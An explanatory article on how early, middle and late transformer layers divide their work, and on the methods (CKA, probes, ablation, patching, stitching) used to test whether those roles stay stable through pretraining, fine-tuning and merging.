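# Do the roles of early and late transformer layers stay stable through training, fine-tuning and merging?

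## What work do early, middle and late layers do?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. It splits text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta whose internals researchers have often studied, has 32 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. A model's layers share one design and differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but after training they do different work. Roughly, the layers nearest the input assemble fragments into words, the middle layers build up meaning, and the last layers determine the next token.

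Once a model can do this, developers keep training it on new text, example answers, human preferences and problems with checkable solutions. Other people then fine-tune it again or merge it with related models. Each saved copy of the weights along the way is a checkpoint. Someone who has worked out what layer 14 does in one checkpoint will want to know whether it does the same in the next. The answer matters a lot for some safety tools. For example, a monitor that looks for deception or harmful requests in a model's internal activations typically reads them at a few chosen layers, and its developers fitted it to one checkpoint.

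### A layer as an addition

Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier token positions to the current one, using several "heads" in parallel. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) give the equations in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. If h is the vector entering a layer at some position, attention computes a from a rescaled copy of h, the MLP computes m from a rescaled copy of h + a, and the layer passes h + a + m to the next layer. If g(h) stands for a + m, the layer turns h into h + g(h).

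*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself. Layers read from it through a linear projection and write to it by adding their outputs.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which preserves earlier information, so a layer can specialise in one narrow job and leave the rest of the vector alone. The stream in Llama 2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, while a single attention head often works in only 64 or 128. An early layer can therefore write information to a subspace that the next ten layers don't use and a much later layer reads.

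But the form h + g(h) doesn't assign a job to any particular layer. It even makes neighbouring layers partly interchangeable. If layer f runs before layer g, the stream leaves the pair as h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)). In the reverse order, it leaves as h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)). When both additions are small compared with h, each layer receives nearly the same input in either order, and both results are about h + f(h) + g(h). Only the first and last layers have a fixed interface, because the first receives raw token embeddings and the last must leave a vector that the model's output matrix can turn into a next-token prediction.

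### The four stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested how much a layer's place matters by deleting a layer, so that the stream skips it, or swapping two neighbouring layers, so that they run in the opposite order. Without retraining the altered model, they compared its predictions with the original's. They used models from five open families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5) with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

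The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy (how often the most likely next token was correct), but the damage varied greatly by layer. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left predictions spread thinly over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, though GPT-2 was mostly unaffected. Deleting a single middle layer had little effect, and swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

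From this pattern, together with several other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that inference runs through four stages.

The first is detokenization. Tokenizers split many words into pieces, and the early layers recombine them. These layers attend mostly to the last few tokens. One head in Pythia 2.8B carries information from the first fragments of words like "refurbishments" to the last fragment, where the model can treat the word as a unit.

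In the next stage, feature engineering, the layers build up what the words mean in context. Lad and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers each trained on one layer's activations, to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream partway through the model to show which token it would predict if it stopped there. In the middle layers, the model had hardly begun to predict, and its output was still spread over many candidates.

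Prediction ensembling starts around the midpoint of the network. The lens predictions narrow towards the final one, and "prediction neurons", which are MLP neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens, appear. They are densest at roughly 85% of the depth. The term "ensembling" reflects a test on GPT-2 XL, in which a classifier did better at predicting whether the next token would end in "-ing" when it used a group of these neurons than when it used any one of them.

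In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the probability of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLPs' additions to the residual stream grow larger. Lad and colleagues call this residual sharpening. When they ran a block of late layers twice, the output distribution became even narrower, as one would expect if those layers remove weak candidates.

The evidence is stronger for some of these stages than for others. Deleting the first layer shows directly that a model cannot work without it. Deleting one middle layer has almost no effect, so the evidence for separating feature engineering from prediction ensembling comes mainly from probes, the logit lens and neuron counts. These methods measure what is present at a given depth but don't show whether the model depends on it.

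The middle layers seem to share a common format for the residual stream but perform different operations on it. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2-7B by replacing a run of middle layers with copies of the centre one. Performance collapsed, falling further than when those layers were skipped entirely. Running the middle layers in random order did much less harm. Order mattered most for mathematics and science-exam questions, and least for tasks that depend on general sense, such as choosing a plausible ending to a story.

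### Where the fragments become words

Detokenization is the best-understood stage. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of it in GPT-2's weights without running any text through the model. They split the first layer's attention scores into a part that depends on the tokens and a part that depends on their positions. The positional part is higher for nearby tokens. In some heads, the token part is higher for fragments that belong together. For the fragment "iens", for example, the highest-scoring earlier token is "sap", as in "sapiens". This mostly fits the four-stage account, but Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token, whereas in GPT-2 its attention evidently depends on neighbouring tokens too.

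In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) located the process in Llama 2-7B by experiment. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and fed them to the model in fragments, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". They compared the stream at the last fragment, near the top of the model, with the stream for the intact word. The model recovered some split words well ("poor" had a cosine similarity of 0.91) but not others ("error", split into "err" and "or", had a similarity of 0.48).

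The two words in each of these pairs share their last fragment and differ only in the first. Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, which replaces an internal state in one run with the corresponding state from another. When they inserted the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the result moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this replacement closed 53% of the gap on average, more than replacing any other single component. With pairs that share the first fragment and differ in the last, the same replacement closed 1%, and replacing the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings over information about the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the current fragment.

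Longer words need slightly more layers. The residual stream holds enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words split into two tokens, and by layer 6 for words split into six. Layer 6 is still only a fifth of the way through the model.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they examined, but the depth of the steps varied with positional encoding, the way a model represents token order. Models with rotary encoding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, finish most of the work within 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position take 5 to 10. BLOOM, which uses a distance penalty called ALiBi, falls between. Model size, tokenizer and training data did not separate the RoPE models from the absolute-position models. Busigin and Pinter suspect that a distance-based head can find the previous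 fragment in one step, while a model with absolute positions has to convert them first, but they have not tested this.

The result covers only English words that have an intact single-token form for comparison, which leaves out the rare words and names that most need detokenization. It also compares different models, not successive checkpoints of the same one. Still, fine-tuning normally doesn't change a model's positional encoding, which gives some reason to expect this stage to stay in the same layers.

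### How blurred the boundaries are

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) propose three stages instead of four, called mix, compress and refine. In many models, the vector at the first token of the text suddenly grows to a thousand or more times its usual length a few layers in. From that depth on, most attention heads attend mainly to that token and so contribute almost nothing, and the set of vectors as a whole collapses towards a single direction. Late in the model, the lengths even out again. On this account, broad mixing between tokens takes up about the first 20% of the depth, compression lasts to about 85%, and refinement takes up the rest.

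The causal evidence for the middle phase is good. When the team removed the first MLP's contribution to that one token in Llama 3 8B, both the compression and the fixation of attention disappeared. The team also studied models with up to 120 billion parameters, far larger than the models on which the four stages are based.

The two schemes agree fairly well on the early and late layers, and the 85% mark coincides with the peak in prediction neurons, but they differ in the middle. Layer 16 of a 32-layer model lies at the border between Lad and colleagues' second and third stages, but deep inside the compression phase. Csordás and colleagues' results support a border at the midpoint. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found that layers in the second half add much less to the residual stream relative to its size, and that skipping one of them hardly affects the computation of later tokens, though it still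 affects the current prediction. Most of these measurements used only ten maths problems. I don't think the two schemes contradict each other, because one is based on attention and geometry and the other on readable predictions, which need not change at the same layer.

 

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) divides the layers in yet another way, by comparing the same question in different languages.

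Lad and colleagues describe their stage boundaries as approximate. Several stages can overlap within one layer, and individual tokens may take different paths from the average. The first and last layers are much more distinct than those between them. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) overwrote layers of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium with one another's weights, for all 276 pairs, and measured the change in the output distribution as KL divergence, where zero means no change. Every pair that included the first or last layer produced a divergence above 2.0, while pairs among layers 4 to 8 mostly produced around 0.04.

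Relative depth is a better way to describe a layer's position than its layer number. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of a shallower Qwen model to each layer of a deeper, separately trained one. Layers at the same fraction of total depth matched best. The deeper model appears to spread similar work over more layers.

Looped models, which run the same block of layers several times before producing a token, help show how far the architecture determines these stages. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that Ouro, a looped model trained from scratch, repeats a pattern of mixing much like an ordinary Llama's within each pass. Ordinary models converted into looped ones kept the stages of their originals. But Huginn-0125's pattern matched no known ordinary model, which Blayney and colleagues attribute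 to its repeated rescaling of the residual stream. This rescaling suppresses the very large activations that mark the compression phase. Training therefore tends to produce the usual stages, but a transformer can work without them.

### The kinds of training a model goes through

Pretraining teaches a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Continued pretraining keeps the same objective but usually uses new or more selective data, such as code, mathematics or another language. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of "midtraining" on selected material, then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle.

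Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. Its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to those judgements and trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a reward model.

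Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with a rule, such as one that checks whether the answer to a maths problem is correct (*Sparsity Curse*, 2026). The model learns from its own attempts, whereas in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) it learns to copy text from another source.

A single model may go through most of these in turn. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes how the small open model OLMo 2 1B went through midtraining, SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR, each starting from the checkpoint that the previous step produced. A layer's role could therefore shift at any of five steps after the main pretraining run.

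Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger one. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of weights trained during fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an addition of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Merging combines the weights of two or more checkpoints, for instance by averaging them number by number. The checkpoints usually descend from the same base model, and in its simplest form merging involves no training.

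### Three senses of "stable"

Whether layers keep their roles through all this depends on what one means by a role.

In the broadest sense, layer roles stay stable if each kind of processing still happens at the same relative depth, with early layers assembling words, middle layers building features and late layers finalizing the prediction.

Location is narrower and refers to the specific layers or components a task depends on. If switching off layer 12 ruined a model's arithmetic before fine-tuning, but switching off layer 14 does so instead afterwards, the location has changed even though the order of work is the same.

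Encoding, a narrower idea still, is how a layer represents a property, such as whether a statement is true. The property often corresponds to a direction in the layer's activation space, and the residual stream lies further along that direction when the property is present. The encoding is stable if the direction stays the same.

Fine-tuning can change how a model encodes information while leaving the order of its processing intact. For example, a shop might run a customer-service chatbot with a probe at layer 15 that alerts staff when a customer is getting angry. The shop then fine-tunes the chatbot on a year of new conversations. The early layers still piece together the customer's words, the model still represents anger around layer 15, and the last layers still produce the reply. But the model now represents anger along a different direction, so the old probe misses it.

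The way a model encodes information can change even when its behaviour does not. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having no privileged set of axes, so one can rotate it, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get the same outputs (leaving aside the rescaling steps, which mostly fold into the neighbouring weights). Each layer still does the same work in the same place. But a probe that scores the stream along a fixed direction w now computes w · Rh instead of w · h, where R is the rotation. If R turns the anger direction perpendicular to w, anger no longer adds anything to the score. Real training does not rotate every matrix together like this, so the example shows only that such a change is possible.

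## How can one tell whether a layer's role has changed?

To tell whether a layer's role has changed, researchers compare the weights and activations of two checkpoints, or alter part of a checkpoint and see what stops working. Behaviour alone is not enough evidence, because a model can give the same answers after its internal directions have rotated. The results often disagree because each measure detects only some kinds of change.

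### Size of the weight change

The measure that takes the least compute requires no text. For each layer, it is the size of the change in the weights divided by the size of the old weights, or ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, where ΔW is the new weights minus the old ones. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

This ratio shows where training changed the weights, but not what effect the change had. Rotating the residual stream can change the weights without affecting the output. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that any invertible matrix A can do the same, because multiplying a layer's activations X by A and the next layer's weights W by A⁻¹ leaves their product, XW, unchanged.

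The effect of a weight change also depends on the layer. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned small models while rescaling every update so that the relative weight change, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, was 0.001 in each layer. With next-token training, the activations of GPT-2 Medium still changed more in layers nearer the output. In Pythia-160M, the change no longer grew with depth.

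### CKA and Procrustes distance

To compare activations, one runs both checkpoints on the same texts. Let X hold a layer's activations in the old checkpoint, with a row for each text and a column for each dimension, and let Y hold the new checkpoint's. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA is the cosine similarity between two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain the dot products between the activations for every pair of texts. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly the two layers arrange the texts relative to each other. If training has only rotated the activations, so that Y = XR, then YYᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ and CKA is 1.

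Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, but not by every invertible transformation. They proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible transformation gives the same result for any layer with at least as many dimensions as there are texts. Llama 2-7B's layers have 4,096 dimensions, so such a measure could distinguish between them only with more than 4,096 texts.

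Procrustes distance finds the rotation (or reflection) that brings Y closest to X, and measures what remains:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YR‖ over all R with RᵀR = I.

If one first scales both tables to norm 1, the distance runs from 0, for activations that are identical up to rotation, to √2.

To test whether layers still do their work in the same order, one can use either measure to compare each layer of the old checkpoint with every layer of the new one and see whether the best match is at the same depth. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) compared 12-layer BERT models that differed only in their random initialisation in this way in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. By CKA, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of another than to layers 4 or 10 of its own. Procrustes distance distinguished layers only when they were four or five apart. Successive checkpoints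 of one model should differ less than separately trained models do, but a stage that moved by a layer or two could still go undetected.

Directions with high variance dominate both scores, but they dominate CKA more than Procrustes distance. A direction with 100 times the variance of another counts 10,000 times as much in CKA and 100 times as much in Procrustes distance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) also derives that CKA depends on the square of the variance, while a close relative of Procrustes distance depends on the variance itself.

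CKA can miss the loss of small components that a classifier relies on. Ding and colleagues deleted components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and had to delete 97% of them before CKA showed a bigger difference than it does between two random initialisations. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment classifier reading that layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance passed the same threshold after about 85% of components were deleted, when accuracy was 70%. By contrast, in an artificial example in *Geometric Stability* (2026), deleting just the largest component cut CKA from 1 to 0.27 and the Procrustes similarity score from 1 to 0.39.

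CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in a large dataset, moving a single point far enough away drives CKA close to zero, even if the two representations are otherwise identical. It also showed that CKA can be pushed up or down with little effect on a network's behaviour. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports that duplicating some features, or rescaling them unequally, can also lower CKA. Outliers are a particular worry in language models because the vectors at the first token are so large that a comparison including them measures little else.

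Uncorrected CKA is too high when there are few texts relative to the number of dimensions. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports values of 0.97 to 0.999 between base models and their post-trained versions, but treats them as weak evidence that the activations match, because they come from 238 texts in about 4,000 dimensions.

A low score needs care as well. Because the residual stream accumulates, a difference at layer 20 may have begun in layer 3.

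### Fresh and frozen probes

A linear probe computes a score w · x + b from an activation x, using weights w and an offset b fitted to labelled examples. A common measure of its quality is AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

A fresh probe fitted to the new checkpoint tests whether a straight boundary in a layer's activations still separates the classes. Repeating this at every layer shows the depth at which the property becomes readable, which is evidence about the order in which the layers do their work. But a fresh probe uses whatever direction works best, so it can't show whether that direction has moved. A frozen probe keeps the w and b fitted to the old checkpoint, so it tests whether the new checkpoint still encodes the property in the same way.

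Fresh probes also stop being informative once they are all highly accurate. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. Mean accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and barely changed over the next 32,000 steps.

Adding random noise to the activations until the probe fails can reveal differences that don't show up in the probe's accuracy. When Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned on three different collections of text, peak probe accuracy was 74–75% each time, but the average noise level at which the probes failed ranged from 5.6 to 7.4. Comparing different depths this way requires scaling the noise to the size of the activations, which were about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones.

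### A rotation of 30 degrees

Suppose a layer of the customer-service chatbot has only two dimensions. Calm messages form a cloud centred on (−1, 0) and angry messages one centred on (1, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe is w = (1, 0), and it raises an alert when the score is above zero.

The centres are d′ = 2 standard deviations apart. For normally distributed scores with equal spread in both classes, the probe's AUC is Φ(d′/√2) ≈ 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

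Further training rotates the whole plane by 30 degrees, which moves the angry centre to (0.87, 0.50) and the calm one to (−0.87, −0.50). The distances between messages don't change, so CKA is 1 and Procrustes distance is 0. A fresh probe learns the new axis, and its AUC is still 0.92. The frozen probe uses only the first coordinate, where the separation between the centres has fallen from 2 to 2 × cos 30° = 1.73, or 87% of what it was. Its AUC falls to 0.89.

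If the later layers' weights rotate to match, the chatbot's replies don't change. But for a matrix that takes input only from these two dimensions, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ is 2 × sin 15° = 0.52, which is a large change.

A rotation of this size is realistic. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports measured angles of 17 to 35 degrees between base models and their successors.

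The 87% figure depends on the clouds being round. If each cloud instead has a standard deviation of 3 at right angles to the anger axis, the rotation brings some of that extra spread into the direction the probe measures, and the variance there becomes 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. The centres are still 1.73 apart, but the standard deviation is now also 1.73. The frozen probe's d′ therefore falls from 2 to 1 and its AUC to 0.76, while CKA remains 1.

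A frozen probe can also keep working while the layer changes. As Tsatsos notes, moving an activation perpendicular to the probe's weight vector w doesn't change the probe's score, and a space with thousands of dimensions has many such directions.

AUC can also miss changes, because it depends only on how the scores rank. Suppose that, in the round-cloud example, training has not only rotated the clouds but also shifted every message by 1 along the first axis. The shift leaves AUC at 0.89, and it leaves CKA at 1 because CKA's formula subtracts the mean. But at the old threshold of zero, the probe now raises a false alarm on 55% of calm messages, up from 16% before the rotation and shift. Anyone using the probe therefore needs to know its operating point, meaning its false-positive and true-positive rates at the actual threshold.

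### Information the model doesn't use

Now suppose that training leaves the layer unchanged but makes the later layers read the second coordinate instead of the first. CKA is 1 and both kinds of probe work well, but the replies no longer depend on whether the customer is angry.

Laubrock asked Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model, whether a person or an AI had written a textbook summary. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed the activations at the summary's tokens, as measured by CKA, and probes transferred well there between the base and final models. But the activations at the position where the model forms its answer changed considerably more, and the AUC of the model's own answers fell from 0.62 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

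A successful probe can reveal little about how a model will answer. Laubrock tested the same model on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base model, a newly trained probe at the last token of the prompt separated true statements from false ones perfectly (AUC 1), but the model's own answers had an AUC of 0.27, so it usually ranked the false statement above the true one. After supervised fine-tuning, the probe and the answers both had an AUC of 1.

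A probe learns from labels which direction to use, but the model's later layers may not use that direction. The information may also come from the words in the input rather than from the model's own processing. In Laubrock's short chat messages, a classifier that only counted words distinguished human from AI writing with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the typical probe. To find out whether a model uses a property, one has to change the model's activations and see what happens to the output.

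### Ablation

Ablation tests where a model performs a function. It switches off a layer or component, by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measures how much worse the model does.

A layer may still have the same role even if removing it does less harm than before. Suppose an attention head in layer 12 normally fetches the answer, and a head in layer 14 fetches it only when it isn't already in the residual stream. Zeroing layer 12 makes the head in layer 14 take over, so accuracy hardly drops. If fine-tuning created that backup, ablation would make layer 12 look less important than before, even though its role hadn't changed. Removing both layers together would reveal the backup.

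The rescaling before each layer can also compensate for a deleted layer. If the stream is the sum of two perpendicular contributions of equal length and one disappears, rescaling the stream to its usual length makes the other 1.41 times as large. For these reasons, the small effect that Lad and colleagues found when they deleted one middle layer doesn't show that the layer does nothing.

Zeroing a layer's output can also exaggerate the layer's importance. Later layers then receive a vector unlike those they received in training, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input rather than the missing information. Replacing the output with its average reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

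### Activation patching between checkpoints

The patching experiments on split words moved a state between two runs of one model. One can also move it between two checkpoints, by running the donor checkpoint on a prompt, saving the residual stream at a chosen layer and set of tokens, and inserting it into the recipient's run on the same prompt. This locates the difference between them. The share of the difference that the patch transfers is

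(patched score − recipient's score) / (donor's score − recipient's score).

For example, on a set of negated statements, the OLMo 2 7B base model's answers had a d′ of 0.34, and the fine-tuned model's had a d′ of 3.09. When Laubrock inserted the fine-tuned model's states into the base model at the statement's tokens after layer 12, the base model's d′ rose to 2.59. The patch transferred 82% of the improvement (2.25 / 2.75).

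From layer 20 onwards, the same patch transferred nothing. By then, attention had already carried information from the base model's version of the statement to the tokens after it. A patch that fails at one layer therefore doesn't rule out that patching the same tokens at an earlier layer would work. A patch that succeeds shows which tokens carry the difference at that layer, but a much earlier layer may have produced it.

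Patching also depends on whether the recipient can decode the donor's encoding. In the two-dimensional example, later layers that had not rotated would detect only 87% of the separation, like the frozen probe.

### Model stitching

Stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, sometimes with a small trainable adapter between them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define a stitching penalty. If B≤ℓ is the first ℓ layers of model B, A>ℓ is the rest of model A, s is the adapter and L is the loss, then

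penalty = min over s of L(A>ℓ ∘ s ∘ B≤ℓ) − L(A).

When L is an error rate, a penalty of 3% means that the swap costs at most three percentage points of accuracy.

Without an adapter, stitching fails even if the two models are identical except for the order of their neurons. Checkpoints that descend from the same weights usually avoid this problem, so Laubrock joined them directly. Varying the layer where they join shows which layers' weights are enough to transfer a change in behaviour, though not that those layers compute it. The hybrids can also behave oddly, and one of Laubrock's judged the textbook summaries better than either checkpoint it came from.

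An adapter can undo a rotation, so stitching can test whether the order of work has changed even when the encoding has. If the stitched model performs well, the lower layers have done enough by that depth for the upper layers to complete the task. But the adapter might do some of the work itself. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by stitching in untrained lower layers, and performance fell sharply, especially at later joins.

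Successfully stitching two models together isn't enough to show that they work alike. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched models trained on different tasks, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such results to standard stitching not accounting for which differences between inputs each model ignores. Researchers can also fit the adapter that joins the models to the receiving model's own activations, which leaves the adapter less room to solve the task itself than training it on the task does. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares the two methods.

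Each measure bears mainly on one sense of stability:

| Measure | Sense it tests |
|---|---|
| Size of weight change | None directly |
| CKA and Procrustes distance | Order of work |
| Fresh probe | Order of work |
| Frozen probe | Encoding |
| Ablation | Location |
| Activation patching between checkpoints | Location |
| Stitching without an adapter | Location |
| Stitching with an adapter | Order of work |

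## When do the roles form in pretraining, and do they keep shifting?

A transformer starts pretraining with random weights, and its middle layers have no particular functions. Specialised components begin to appear within the first few billion tokens. After that, the broad division of functions across layers mostly holds, while individual heads keep gaining and losing functions until late in training.

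### What layers compute only together

*Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) measured how much each layer's contribution to the residual stream depends on what earlier layers added in trained models, and when in training that dependence begins. Without it, a 32-layer model would amount to 32 separate corrections of the same input, and no layer could build on another's output.

Take two layers, with layer i before layer j. Layer j adds gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) to the stream if layer i has run, and gⱼ(h) if the model skips layer i. Kim and Lim call the difference the connected component:

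U = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h).

Suppose the stream is a single number, h = 1. Layer 1 always adds 1, and layer 2 adds the square of the number it receives. With both layers running, layer 2 receives 2 and adds 4. Without layer 1, it receives 1 and adds 1. The connected component is 4 − 1 = 3. Kim and Lim divide its size by the size of what the last layer adds with both layers running, which gives 3/4 = 0.75. If layer 2 added the same number with or without layer 1, the score would be 0.

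The connected component thus measures how far the later layer departs from the approximation under which neighbouring layers are interchangeable.

With three layers, the measure also has to remove everything that one or two of them explain. Suppose layers 1 and 2 each add 1, and layer 3 adds the square of its input. If h starts at 1, layer 3 adds 9 when both earlier layers run, 4 when only one does, and 1 when neither does. The three-layer component is 9 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 2, or 0.22 of the 9 that layer 3 adds when both run. If layer 3 instead added a copy of its input, the component would be 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0, because layer 3 would respond to each earlier layer separately.

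For a set T of any size, the definition is

U_T(h) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) F_S(h), summed over all subsets S of T,

where F_S(h) is the stream after only the layers in S have run. A set of k layers has 2ᵏ subsets, so the cost grows quickly. Kim and Lim stopped at windows of six neighbouring layers, which take 64 partial runs each.

### How coordination grows

The measure was applied to five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to OLMo 1B and Amber 7B. All three families have published checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. The average score rose in all 35 combinations of the seven models and five window sizes. The smallest rise was by a factor of 1.62, for pairs of layers in Pythia-1B.

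| Model | Pairs of layers, first → last checkpoint | Windows of six layers, first → last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 → 0.69 | 0.06 → 1.38 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber 7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

A score can exceed 1 because the component adds and subtracts several hypothetical writes, and the result can be larger than the real write. The growth for six-layer windows looks large (a factor of 64 in Pythia-6.9B) mainly because the starting value is so close to zero.

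The first and last checkpoints also fall at different points in training for different families. Pythia's series starts from random weights but ends at 134 billion tokens, less than halfway through its training. OLMo's starts at 4 billion tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, the scores stayed near their starting level until about 2.1 billion tokens and then climbed. OLMo's first checkpoint therefore probably already has some learned coordination, and the table may understate OLMo's rise.

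To test whether the component affects predictions, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the stream just after the last layer of the window and let the remaining layers run. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. They measured the effect in perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, so higher is worse. Subtracting the component raised perplexity more than subtracting the random vector in all 35 cases. For three-layer windows in Pythia-6.9B, removing the component multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing the random vector multiplied it by 2.0. The differences were small in Amber, where the factors for four-layer windows, for example, were 1.1 and 1.04.

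A random vector is a lenient comparison because, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, it will mostly miss the directions that later layers read. Almost anything a real layer writes might do more harm. The test shows that the connected component is more than a by-product of the arithmetic, but not that it matters more than the rest of a layer's output.

In Pythia-410M, coordination became concentrated in a band of layers a little way in from the input. This fits with Lad and colleagues' finding that swapping two middle layers usually does little harm. Kim and Lim also found that pairs of layers with more similar activations, as measured by CKA, tended to coordinate less. But similarity did not reliably predict which layers could be removed with little harm. Removing the two neighbouring layers rated most redundant by CKA raised Amber's perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the two rated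 least redundant raised it only to 26.9.

The method covers only neighbouring layers, so it misses cases where, for example, layer 20 uses information produced by layer 3. Kim and Lim acknowledge that it also doesn't show whether coordination makes a model more capable or whether learning harder predictions makes the layers coordinate.

### The first specialised parts

Induction heads are among the first attention heads to develop an identifiable function during training. When the text has contained "A B" and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. The usual mechanism needs two layers, because a head in an earlier layer has to record, at each token, which token came before it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that all the small attention-only models it studied, except the one with a single layer, form these heads abruptly early in training and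 get better at using context at the same moment.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that induction heads emerge in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, regardless of model size. Kim and Lim's scores for Pythia-1.4B start to climb at about the same point. The two may be linked, since induction requires one layer to build on another, but this is a guess because Kim and Lim did not track induction heads.

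The training text affects how early induction heads form. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training samples contributed most to forming these heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models with up to 10% of the samples removed or repeated. Removing the most influential samples delayed the heads, and repeating them made the heads form earlier. Doing the same with an equal number of random samples had little effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code.

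However, all the retrained models ended with similar head scores. The scores rose noticeably even when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from 95% of the samples. Induction reduces prediction loss on so much ordinary text that no small set of samples seems essential for learning it.

Whole layers become distinct from one another more gradually. In the models studied in *Logic Before Language* (2026), many pairs of layers had high CKA similarity at early checkpoints. Later, the layers formed distinct blocks of similar layers. These blocks were clearer in models that had first trained on formal logical derivations. Models with and without this training differed most in their middle layers. So the training data can affect both how sharply and how quickly the layers divide.

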